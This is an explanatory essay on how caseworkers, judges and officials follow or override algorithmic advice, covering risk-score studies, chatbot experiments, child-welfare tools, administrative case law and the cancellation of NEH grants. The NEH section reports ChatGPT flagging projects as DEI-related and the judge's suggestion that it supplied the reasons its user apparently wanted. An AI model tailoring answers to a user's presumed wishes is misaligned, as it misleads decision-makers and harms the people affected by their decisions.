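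In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used the cutoff to measure the effect of the recommendation for diversion. People one point below the cutoff are much like people one point above it, but only those below it get the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

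Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Overall, nonviolent offenders were imprisoned as often and for as long as before. Judges had become harsher towards people with high scores and more lenient towards those with low ones, but there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

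Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The version published in 2024 estimates that full compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Low compliance may therefore mean that judges had a different aim from the tool's designers rather than that they predicted badly.

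Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial gaps widened statewide, but the gaps did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) also found that Virginia judges used the tool very unevenly, and a survey showed sharply divided opinions of it.

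A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, lowered average sentences, although it was meant to do the opposite. A high score allowed judges to impose longer sentences than the guidelines normally recommended, but a low score did not allow shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as a possible explanation, that judges felt safer being lenient when a form showed that the offender had not scored high, which is the same kind of cover that Albright described.

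### Dane County: a randomised trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the PSA in a randomised trial that assigned cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. At a person's first hearing, the judge decided whether to release them on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area.

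Imai and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found only suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis by several of the same researchers, examined whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Accuracy is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But because cases were assigned at random, those decided with and without the PSA should contain about the same share of people who would have offended after such a release. If judges with the PSA released fewer of these people on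 a signature, they must have required cash bail from more of them, so the researchers could compare error rates without knowing the answer in each case. They found that the PSA did not make judges more accurate, and that following its recommendations automatically would have produced worse results than judges deciding alone.

This is a stronger design than those in Kentucky and Virginia, but the trial covered one county, and 1,891 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The trial may also have changed how judges behaved. A judge who sees a score in only some cases may pay it less attention than one who sees it every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to a tool in different ways, and the estimated effect changed with how responsive they were.

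### When overriding the advice helps

Dane County's judges did better than the tool, but that is not true everywhere. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied pretrial decisions in a US city from October 2016 to March 2020, where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. An agency therefore can't tell from a high override rate alone whether the overrides reflect careful judgement or guesswork.

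Officials outside the courts may override risk tools' recommendations much less often than judges do. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article on immigration detention, notes that Virginia judges rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. Officers at the US immigration enforcement agency almost never rejected their tool's advice to detain. The article suggests that these officers may lack the independence that judges have. It also warns that an agency can quietly change its policy by changing what the tool recommends.

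Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that little evidence shows when overriding the scores improves those decisions. Their review is not exhaustive and mostly covers the United States. It leaves out tools that summarise or draft documents, partly because risk scores are easier to study. A court can find out whether someone missed a hearing, but it has no comparable way to test whether a legal opinion was correct.

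### What carries over to assistants

The findings on how officials use advice apply best to language model assistants. Mr Firth, like the judges in Virginia, has aims of his own, and his colleagues may follow the same assistant more or less closely than he does. An agency should therefore compare individual officials as well as averages, and keep doing so after the first few months. The Home Office piloted its asylum tools for only a few months, which was too short to detect a change like the one in Kentucky.

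Drafts probably provide cover too. If Mr Firth signed a draft refusal of Ms Rudd's claim and an appeal tribunal overturned it, he could say that he had followed the agency's own tool. If he granted the claim despite the draft and an auditor later questioned the payment, the draft would make him look careless. He also works for the agency that chose the assistant, which makes him more like an immigration officer than a judge. The modest effects of risk scores in criminal courts are therefore weak grounds for expecting caseworkers to resist a draft.

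They are weaker still for summaries. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a score as a prediction from recorded facts. The judge can see those facts too, along with details the tool does not record and irrelevant distractions. A judge who ignores the score still has the recorded facts and the other details. But if Mr Firth had ignored the summary, he would have had only 1,140 unread pages, including the one with the note that contradicted it.

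The methods used to measure the effects of risk scores are the hardest part of this earlier work to apply to language model assistants. In Virginia, researchers could compare people on either side of a cutoff, and disagreements were easy to count because the box was either ticked or not. A summary has no cutoff, and if an official keeps four paragraphs of a draft and rewrites the fifth, it isn't obvious whether that counts as an override. A score's rule is also fixed, so *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) could use the Dane County data to look for better rules without a new trial. Changing an assistant's instructions could alter every sentence it produces, so old cases would reveal much less about the new version.

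Agencies could still copy the Dane County design. Ms Rudd's agency, for example, could provide summaries only for even-numbered claims and compare how often officials granted benefits with and without them. A difference would show that summaries affect outcomes, but not which decisions were better. To learn that, the agency could ask experienced officials to decide a sample of claims again from the full files, without telling them the first result. Equal grant rates would not prove that summaries were harmless, because wrongful refusals and wrongful grants could cancel out.

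The criticism of the Loomis warnings also applies to the notices that now accompany many assistants. "This summary may omit relevant information" is true of every summary, and Mr Firth can't do much with it. Suppose the notice said instead that, in a check of 200 disability files, 30 summaries had left out evidence, usually from a physiotherapist, that contradicted a surgeon. He would then know how often the problem occurs and what to look for. The agency would have to check the 200 files before it could write that notice.

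## How far caseworkers follow advice

Researchers could measure the effect of the risk score in Dane County because judges decided some cases without it. Most agencies have no such comparison. They count how often officials agree with a tool or override it, but neither figure measures the tool's influence.

The influence of advice is the difference between what an official decides with it and what the same official would have decided without it. Suppose the assistant at Ms Rudd's agency recommended refusing 200 claims, and officials refused 190 of them. If they would have refused 185 without the recommendation, the advice raised the number of refusals by 5. If they would have refused only 120, it raised the number by 70. Officials agreed with the assistant 95% of the time in both situations, so an auditor could not tell the two apart from that rate alone.

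Even the change in the total number of refusals can understate how many people the advice affected. The advice might have turned 12 grants into refusals and irritated some officials into granting 7 claims they would otherwise have refused. Refusals would have risen by only 5, but 19 claimants would have received a different decision.

Courts face the same problem. The finding about banks in the SCHUFA case was an agreement rate, which did not show how many refused applicants would have received a loan without the score.

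The effect of advice also depends on the conditions the caseworker would have worked under without it. If Mr Firth's agency had given him one hour to read all 1,140 pages, he might well have missed page 812 anyway, and the summary would have made no difference to Ms Rudd. If he would have had a week, the summary may be why she did not get the benefit.

### How researchers measure influence

To measure a tool's effect, researchers can decide at random who gets it, or in which cases, because an official can't decide the same claim twice without remembering the first attempt. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The tool suggested topics to raise with the claimant or the employer and then drafted the questions. Each official worked on past claims, alternating between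 weeks with and without the tool, and together they produced 788 drafts.

All eight officials called the tool useful, but their questions were about as good without it as with it. It saved them an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could be chance. Reviewers who did not know the origin of each draft compared questions from the model alone with those the department had sent. They preferred the model's in 54% of 90 comparisons and the department's in 31%. Many agencies would have bought the tool on the basis of this comparison and the officials' opinions. The officials' unaided questions were also better than the ones the department had sent, perhaps because they had no backlog to clear or knew that someone would check their work. Anyone comparing the officials' work with old files would have wrongly attributed this improvement to the tool.

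Some officials' results differed from the average. Two said the tool often pointed them to topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with it. Two people are too few to establish much. The researchers also used a model that was small even by the standards of the time, because the claims data could not leave the department's own systems.

Researchers can measure a tool's overall effect by randomly assigning access to it, but this doesn't show whether officials follow good advice and reject bad advice. To test that, researchers show people advice that is right on some questions and deliberately wrong on others, and compare their answers with those of people who received no advice. Doing this to real claimants would be unethical, so these experiments use invented or closed cases, and people may take less care when a mistake harms no one.

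A third method is to record a person's view before the advice appears. For example, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measures how much workers gained from an AI's suggestions by comparing each worker's initial choice with their final answer. This gives a result for each person, but people who have written down a view may want to defend it, so the method may underestimate the advice's influence. It also works poorly for summaries. Mr Firth would have had to read the file to form a view before seeing the summary, and the summary was supposed to save him that work.

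### Right and wrong answers about food benefits

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Mr Firth's question about seated work. The experiment, run in Los Angeles in 2025, involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

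Thirty-one of them saw only the question and a card with the client's details. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer that appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had fixed these answers in advance, so that each caseworker's "chatbot" was right between 53% and 100% of the time.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
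| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because the questions were hard enough that unaided caseworkers got only half of them right. But the gains levelled off once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau". With a perfect chatbot, caseworkers answered 65% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22% on their own, though they could have got every one right by copying its answers.

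Caseworkers also relied on the chatbot too much. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 19%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which three quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two thirds.

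Caseworkers probably made both kinds of mistake because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was. Encouraging them to trust it more would therefore lead them to accept more bad suggestions as well as more good ones.

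These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. On easy questions, a right suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 50, so the chatbot would have to be right roughly five times in six to break even. On hard questions, a right suggestion added 45 points, and a wrong one could take away at most 22, because caseworkers scored only 22% without the chatbot. A chatbot that was right a third of the time would therefore at least break even. The estimate for easy questions is based on only four questions, but the difference between the two estimates is large.

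The accuracy of real chatbots is not far above five in six. Nava, a public-services technology company, built one for caseworkers like these. It answered 85% of the experiment's questions correctly, but only 76% of a sample that the researchers rewrote without multiple-choice options. In October 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a separate test of guidance on food benefits, scored 76.93%. Chatbots presumably do better than these averages on easy questions, but an agency should measure that accuracy separately, because its staff would mostly have answered those questions correctly without help. For example, an experienced caseworker might have remembered that seated work counts only if the claimant can keep it up through a normal working day.

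The participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the suggestions contained no links to the rules. Mr Firth did have a link, which might have protected him if he had clicked it and read on. The suggestions saved hardly any time, as caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. Some staff may also stop using such a tool in everyday work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of Nava's chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

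### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag, as when nobody looked for an eviction in a letter labelled "change of address". People also sometimes ignore a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

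The Los Angeles caseworkers may have shown automation bias, but they might have followed a colleague's wrong answer just as readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this possibility by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They found no evidence of automation bias. This result counts against the idea that people defer to machines in particular, but people can still give too much weight to advice from any source.

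Their second experiment repeated the comparison and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This is selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes about the person or group. The same pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert to the problem.

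Selective adherence would be easy to miss in an agency's statistics. Suppose officials reject 20% of the assistant's draft refusals overall, but 30% for one ethnic group and 10% for another. An agency that tracked only the overall rate would miss the difference. Even with rates for each group, it couldn't tell whether officials were treating the groups differently, because the assistant may have made more mistakes about the first group. The agency could learn more by giving officials copies of the same closed file with different names on it.

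### When Allegheny County's tool showed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment with planted errors on real cases. County staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates each report from 1 to 20. If the tool gives any child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, it marks the report for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

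The county later found that the tool had been reading some families' records as zeros, so staff had seen some wrong scores, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did up to the end of 2017.

Staff did respond to the tool. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have marked for investigation, and this rose to 71% after it was introduced. But they seem to have noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that range, which suggests that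 staff had picked the right families to investigate.

Staff were less successful when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The gap suggests that they noticed something was wrong in some of the mistaken cases, but they still investigated most of those families. We don't know how many of those investigations the tool caused, because staff might have investigated some of the families because of the call alone. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a decision that differs from it is not necessarily a mistake.

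Later work on the same tool seems to conflict on race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the computing research group GroupLens, reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the decisions staff made with it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this result as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding its errors.

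Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions staff made with the tool to decisions made before its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 points.

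Two of these three researchers helped develop the tool, and the comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed much the same. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that an earlier evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences between racial groups. The findings are compatible, because people using a tool can produce smaller gaps than either would alone. Whether a researcher credits staff or the tool with narrowing the gap depends on which of the two they choose as the baseline.

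### Influence without agreement

A tool can also change decisions without making people agree with it more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports about children to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years.

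Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result narrowly meets the threshold (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor did they investigate high-scoring children more often.

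An agency that measured the score's influence by how often teams' decisions agreed with it would have concluded that it had none. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on matters it did not cover. Notes from meetings where the score was available mentioned siblings and custody more often. For children with a longer history at the agency, the notes also contained more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". The improvement came almost entirely from complicated cases.

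A summary could help in the same way, because officials who don't have to hunt for dates and diagnoses have more time for the difficult part of a claim. But the Colorado teams heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, whereas Mr Firth started with the summary, which directed his attention to the surgeon's letter and away from the physiotherapist's note. Even if he had disagreed with every conclusion in the draft, he could still have spent his time on the wrong pages.

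### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring a person to supervise an algorithm can do more harm than good. Governments adopt these rules because they worry that algorithms are inaccurate, biased or inflexible. Green thinks people can't reliably correct those faults, and that an agency that can point to a human supervisor faces less pressure to fix the algorithm or give it up. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

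In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers given a wrong suggestion did worse than those given none, and in the simulation, most doctors missed the errors in drafted replies. Both results support the claim that supervision is unreliable. The Home Office's asylum summaries fit the rest of the argument quite well, because the department mainly answers concerns about faulty summaries by saying that officials must read the whole transcript anyway.

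However, Green's claim is too strong as a general rule, because removing people from decisions about whether to visit a family would probably have made those decisions worse. Staff in Allegheny County prevented many of the mistakes that faulty scores would have caused if the county had acted on them automatically. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

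Human oversight works in some offices and fails in others, so an agency that relies on it should have to show that its own staff catch its tool's errors. A job description that lets an official disagree with the tool is not evidence that they do. Even with good evidence, it would remain an open question whether the agency should use the tool for that purpose at all.

### What helps staff notice a mistake

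The effort needed to disagree can't fully explain how often caseworkers follow advice. Caseworkers in Los Angeles could reject a suggestion by choosing another answer, yet many followed wrong suggestions. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close reports that the tool had marked for investigation, but they still closed about a third of them.

The effort of overriding the tool's default seems to matter. The racial gap in investigations narrowed mainly among high-risk reports, which the tool sends for investigation by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe this as an effect of recommendations, which a score alone might not have had.

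Access to independent information probably explains more of the difference. Allegheny staff knew what the caller had reported and could open the county's records, which contained the correct data even when the tool had read zeros. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only a question, a short card and their own memory. This ranking is a judgement, because the tasks also differed in other ways and no experiment has varied all these conditions separately.

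De-Arteaga and colleagues add that Allegheny's staff had learned to assess reports before the tool arrived, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also point out that the tool showed a score without the facts behind it. If it had listed those facts, staff might have spotted the zeros. Or they might have trusted the list, stopped opening the records and missed more errors. Such a list would be much like the summary of Ms Rudd's file.

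Workload affects whether caseworkers use the information they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links overreliance on machines to complex tasks and time pressure. They also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. But accountability can have the opposite effect if staff must give reasons only when they reject the tool's advice, as Privacy International says of the Home Office's IPIC tool. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously on every report, whether or not they followed the score, and usually wrote down what they had discussed.

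Mr Firth is in a worse position than Allegheny's staff in nearly every respect, so their success is weak evidence that he would catch a bad summary.

His agency could test this by giving 40 caseworkers the same closed claim, with access to the complete file. Twenty would also receive a summary that includes the physiotherapist's note, and the other 20 would receive one that leaves it out. If 6 in the first group refused the claim and 16 in the second, the omission would have caused about 10 of those 16 refusals, even if every caseworker sincerely said the summary had made no difference.

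## How courts establish who decided

A court can't run that experiment on Ms Rudd's refusal, because Mr Firth has already decided her claim. A judge would have only the letter, the file and perhaps Mr Firth's account of what he did. Judges are used to such evidence, because ministers and senior officials have always signed papers that other people prepared. The rules judges developed concern clerks, inspectors and civil servants, but most could also apply when a machine prepared the papers.

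### The two Morgan rulings

The US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not had the full hearing the law required. The court said that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered the evidence himself.

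This allows for an assistant that sifts evidence. But a language model may not count as competent if nobody has measured how often its summaries leave out important evidence. Mr Firth also had to consider the evidence himself, and he read little more than two pages about it.

The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after a trial court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Court disapproved of the questioning. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

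The 1936 ruling therefore gives people a right to a decision by an official who has considered the evidence, and the 1941 ruling makes it hard to show that the official didn't consider it. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a motorway through a park in Memphis, allows challengers to question officials in some cases. If the official made formal findings at the time of the decision, the challenger first needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. If there are no findings, questioning the official may be the only way to learn what happened.

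The assistant wrote the full page of findings in Ms Rudd's refusal, but in an American court those findings could still protect Mr Firth from having to say whether he had read page 812.

### When a briefing leaves something out

The mining company Peko-Wallsend had an interest in a uranium deposit in Australia's Northern Territory. A land commissioner recommended granting an area to Aboriginal claimants, and his report understated the harm this would do to the company. The company wrote to the government to correct this. A later minister approved the grant after reading a departmental briefing that did not mention the correction.

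The High Court of Australia held in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986) that the minister's approval was invalid. He could rely on a summary instead of reading every paper, but the law required him to consider the harm to others, using the most current information his department held. The summary left out an important fact that he was bound to consider, so he had failed to consider it. Leaving out an insignificant fact would not have made the approval invalid.

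The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *National Association of Health Stores* (2005). The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal product linked to liver damage, and traders complained that the minister's briefing had left out information about a leading expert. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the argument that the law should treat ministers as knowing whatever their civil servants know, since a minister could then lawfully decide something he knew nothing about. The minister had to know enough to make an informed decision, but the traders still lost because the missing information was not important enough to prevent that.

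Under both rulings, a department can't defend a decision by pointing out that the missing fact was somewhere in its files. Ms Rudd could argue that the same applies to a fact in the assistant's input. The barristers who advised on the UK's asylum tools made that argument about interview transcripts. It would not matter whether a colleague or a machine had left out the physiotherapist's note. She would need to show that Mr Firth had to consider the note, that it was important, and that he did not consider it. She would not need to prove that the summary was a recommendation, or even that it influenced him.

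The first two points look strong, because the note directly concerns whether she can do seated work. The third is harder to prove, because Mr Firth could open the whole file and a court might assume that he did, whereas the minister in Peko-Wallsend never had the letters. The refusal does not mention the note, but that alone would not prove he never saw it. Her best evidence would be the summary, if she could get it.

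### Signing what somebody else decided

Officials must also make decisions themselves unless the law permits delegation. In English law, the 1943 *Carltona* ruling allows civil servants to use a minister's powers in the minister's name. For British benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 goes further and allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for its operation.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision that the housing minister signed.

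An agency that told caseworkers to sign whatever the assistant drafted would probably have the same problem as the minister in *Lavender*. The court's task in that case was easy because the minister had stated his policy in the refusal itself, but few agencies would put such an instruction in writing. A high rate of signed drafts would be much weaker evidence that officials had given up the decision.

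### Why people often can't challenge advice

Ms Rudd can challenge the refusal, but American law makes it difficult to challenge the advice behind it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on suing federal agencies, courts normally review only an agency's final action.

Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and sued over the Commerce Secretary's decision to count federal employees posted abroad as residents of their home states. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary's census report was not final action under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because it went to the President, who could still change the figures before sending his own statement to Congress. The President's statement was final, but courts could not review it under the APA because the Act does not treat the President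 as an agency. The court still considered the constitutional objections and rejected them.

*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) concerned a commission's recommendation to close the Philadelphia naval shipyard. The President could approve or reject the commission's whole list, so the recommendation was not final. The court also refused to review the President's choice, because the statute left it to his discretion.

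This approach means agencies don't have to defend advice that nobody followed, but it can leave a gap when the advice contains all the reasoning and courts cannot review the person who formally decides. The CJEU worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

The Supreme Court considered the practical force of advice in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). A wildlife agency had issued an opinion on how an irrigation project should protect endangered fish. The agency running the project could technically ignore the opinion, but would have risked penalties by doing so. The court therefore let ranchers who depended on the water challenge the opinion itself.

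A draft from Ms Rudd's assistant has no such legal force, and Mr Firth can delete it without penalty. She would do better to challenge the refusal and use the draft as evidence. The label on her letter is a harder case, because it delayed her by weeks without leading to a separate decision she could appeal.

### Two cases about computers

Australian judges have disagreed about whether a computer-generated letter is a decision. Jim Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. In 2014 an officer typed information into a system that produced a standard letter. The letter offered to settle the debt if Pintarich paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

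In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion and then express it. The tax office's letter expressed a conclusion, but nobody there had decided to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

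The majority's approach could have odd results for drafts. If Mr Firth signed the refusal without forming any view, Ms Rudd could argue that nobody had decided her claim. This might help her, but she would still be waiting for a decision. And if the assistant had drafted a letter granting the benefit, the agency might use the same argument to withdraw it. A court would probably treat the signature as strong evidence that he had reached a conclusion, so the argument would be hard for either side to win.

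In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian man who planned to start a business challenged the refusal of his work permit. He objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, software that gathers information from immigration files and displays it for officers. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled material for the decision, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The court therefore considered whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether the department had used artificial intelligence.

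This approach is attractive because it focuses on the result, and an unreasonable refusal is no better when a person prepared it by hand. But the court reads the reasons and the record, and both can look sound even if the software didn't show the officer something.

### Cancelled grants and a question for ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, museums and libraries. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled in their favour.

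McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes how the grants were chosen in far more detail than is usual for a government decision. NEH staff first rated active grants as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration opposed. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

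Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. The sheet of answers has about 1,160 rows.

Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications. The words "at all" in the question also made a yes likely for almost any project that involved people or culture. ChatGPT linked DEI to the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for one that brought together veterans in West Texas. McMahon thought ChatGPT might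 have supplied the reasons it inferred that Fox wanted. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by wording the question more neutrally.

Fox pasted the answers into spreadsheets alongside the staff ratings. Each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a short "DEI Rationale". The lists went to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he agreed that several identified no connection with DEI.

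McMahon counted 1,057 grants that lost their funding solely because this process had marked them as DEI. DOGE cancelled others because the previous administration had awarded them, and only about 40 grants from those years survived.

### How the judge found who held control

The government argued that McDonald had decided and DOGE had advised him. The executive orders that set up DOGE supported this, because they directed its teams to advise agency heads. In a separate case about access to DOGE's records, the government's lawyers had described DOGE's authority to the Supreme Court as "purely advisory". McDonald also testified that he "was the final decider".

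McMahon compared these formal roles with what people had done.

| Part of the process | On paper | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The agency decides, with DOGE's advice | Fox and Cavanaugh chose the final criteria |
| List of grants to cancel | The chairman approves it | Fox prepared it, and added grants that staff had marked "N/A" |
| Disagreements | The chairman can reject advice | Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the chairman's requests |
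| Notices | The chairman signs them | DOGE wrote and sent them from an outside address, over McDonald's typed name |
| Reasons | The chairman can explain them | McDonald could not say why some grants survived |

The disagreements are probably the best evidence of who decided. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding if the rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had both rejected the recommendation. On 31 March Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and that they would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure.

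NEH's chairs had accepted its advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, but they could always have refused them. McDonald, however, tried to refuse some of DOGE's cancellations and failed.

McMahon also gave little weight to McDonald's later statement that he had decided, because his emails contradicted it. The Wisconsin court in Loomis had been more willing to accept a judge's later assurance that a risk score had made no difference.

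This way of finding the decider would work in an agency where managers forced caseworkers to accept the assistant's drafts. It would not help much with Mr Firth. Nobody overruled him, and he could have granted the claim that afternoon, but he lacked the information to decide well. If someone were allowed to ask him why the physiotherapist's opinion had not persuaded him, and he could not say, a judge could infer that he had never read it.

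### What the ruling rests on

McMahon did not apply any rule on automated decisions. She ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- Congress gave authority over the grants to NEH's chair, and no law gave DOGE power to cancel them.
- The government violated the right to free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them, or because of their link to the previous administration.
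- It violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose grants.

The first ground was about which people had decided, so it would have succeeded even if Fox had written every rationale himself instead of using ChatGPT. For the other two, ChatGPT's answers helped to show why the grants had lost their funding. Hundreds of those answers cited a project's focus on a particular group, such as Black Americans or Jewish women.

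The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discriminatory classification. McMahon rejected this, holding that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they "are the Government's own". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant, and Fox had defended some of the answers under questioning.

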